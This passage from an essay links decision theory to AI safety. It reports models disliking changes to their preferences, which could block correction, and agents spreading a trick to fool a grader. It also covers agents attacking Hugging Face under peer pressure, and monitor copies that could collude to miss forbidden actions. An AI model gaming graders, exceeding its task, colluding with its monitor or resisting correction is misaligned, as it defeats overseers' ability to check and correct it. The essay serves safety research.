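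Even so, it identifies a choice that developers make whether or not they notice it. The first scoring rule treats the other answers as fixed, as CDT does, and the second treats them as varying together, as EDT and FDT do. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) had already analysed agents that try to please an overseer. Such an agent's behaviour can depend on both the decision theory it uses to seek approval and the one its overseer uses to judge its actions. Someone who had never studied decision theory could run the experiment on Kimi, but would have had little reason to think of it.

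### Preferences that fit a utility function

Expected utility also requires preferences, and nobody wrote those into language models either. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 models had preferences that a utility function could describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order to cancel any tendency to choose the first.

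Preferences that run in a circle, like the earlier ones for apples, bananas and cherries, cannot fit a utility function. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of pairwise preference, two of which are circular, so a model answering at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, and used these to predict comparisons they had held back. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their possible results, which is the value given by the expected utility formula.

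The objection that every agent trivially maximises something does not apply to these findings, because 500 utilities had to account for up to 124,750 pairs, including pairs not used to calculate them. Coherent preferences can evidently arise from training on text, without a designer specifying them.

The evidence that models' stated preferences predict their actions is weaker. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time. The basic test also made a model choose A or B, so it could not say that two outcomes mattered equally. This is a serious problem for the most striking result, that GPT-4o's choices implied a trade of about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny any such preference when asked directly, and the test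 cannot show which answer would guide its actions. Studies of language models' choices between gambles have also reached different conclusions about how rational the models are and how closely they resemble people.

Mazeika and colleagues described to models futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models expressed more dislike of these futures, especially when the reversed preference was strong. This is a weak form of the goal preservation that SIAI expected and that Yudkowsky argued for with his example of Gandhi and the pill, though these models have no explicit utility function to preserve. The researchers stress that the models stated a dislike, which is different from resisting a change. SIAI wanted an AI to keep its goals because it assumed designers would have chosen the right ones. In a model whose goals came out of training, the same tendency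 could prevent people from correcting a mistake.

### Agents that copy each other

Knowing one model's preferences is not enough to predict how a group of models will behave. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work together on 71 mathematical problems. The agents solved 37 in 57 minutes. One agent then found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through messages and a shared library of notes, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in under competitive pressure.

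The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seem to have copied one another too. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes one agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Redwood Research suggests that when developers train agents to help other agents with parts of a task, the agents may develop a general habit of complying with their peers and copying them.

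Decision theory contributes little to explaining these events. Seeing what others had done caused the agents to do the same. CDT has no difficulty with this kind of cause, and no agent needed to reason about a distant copy. Experiments on trained models are a better way to find out how strong this habit of copying is and what weakens it. The experiments also need to involve groups, because tests of single agents can miss the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety is often "non-compositional", meaning that a system can be unsafe even when its parts are safe. In one of its cases, hackers divided an attack into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it knew very little about how agents behave in groups.

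Decision theory is more useful for one safety problem. Developers often use one model to monitor another, and the two may be copies. If a model attempts something forbidden in 10% of its tasks, and its monitor misses 10% of those attempts independently, attempts go undetected in 1% of tasks. A monitor that is a copy of the model may let every attempt through if it expects the model to do the same for it, which would raise the figure to 10%. The two could do this without communicating. Anthropic cites this as a reason to measure models' agreement with evidential decision theory (EDT), since models inclined towards it may cooperate more easily with each other and be harder to use as monitors of themselves.

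A CDT agent would have no such reason to protect its copy, so a developer might prefer it as a monitor. But it would be worse at cooperating with copies when people wanted it to. To choose between the two kinds of agent, developers need to understand where the theories differ and test which one a given model resembles. Researchers can begin both tasks with theories published by 2017, and have not had to wait for a solution to logical counterfactuals or the Löb obstacle. This is therefore a case for safety researchers to learn some decision theory, but a much weaker case for completing the theory first.

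### Influence diagrams and written rules today

Safety researchers still make modest use of Bayesian networks, mainly as tools for reasoning about learned systems. Risk analysts use them to combine estimates of the steps by which an AI might contribute to an attack or an accident. Researchers also look for unwanted incentives before training begins by using causal influence diagrams, a causal form of the diagrams that Henrion and colleagues drew for heart patients.

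Take a program that recommends news articles and receives a reward for each click. Its diagram has two paths from the decision to the reward:

article → click → reward

article → reader's opinions → later clicks → reward

Because of the second path, the program can increase its reward by changing the reader's opinions. A designer can remove that path by rewarding the clicks that the reader's original opinions would have led to, since the program cannot change those original opinions. Richens, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, is one of the researchers developing this causal approach to incentives and agency. The diagram cannot show that a trained program will pursue the reward in it, and a program with no incentive to change anyone's opinions may still do so as a side effect. But a designer can use a diagram with only a few arrows to identify a badly chosen reward without experimenting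 on readers.

Theory of this kind can also apply to systems that nobody designed in detail. In 2024 Richens and his colleague Tom Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The theorem applies to neural networks as well as hand-written programs. Defenders of agent foundations hoped for general results of this sort, though this one doesn't establish what goals an agent has.

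Expert systems like MYCIN play little part in this work, but developers still use hand-written rules around the learned models. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect when a request to Fable 5 concerns subjects such as cybersecurity or dangerous biology. In its apps, a fixed rule then sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A specialist can read and correct that rule as easily as one of MYCIN's, but its reliability depends on the learned classifier that triggers it.
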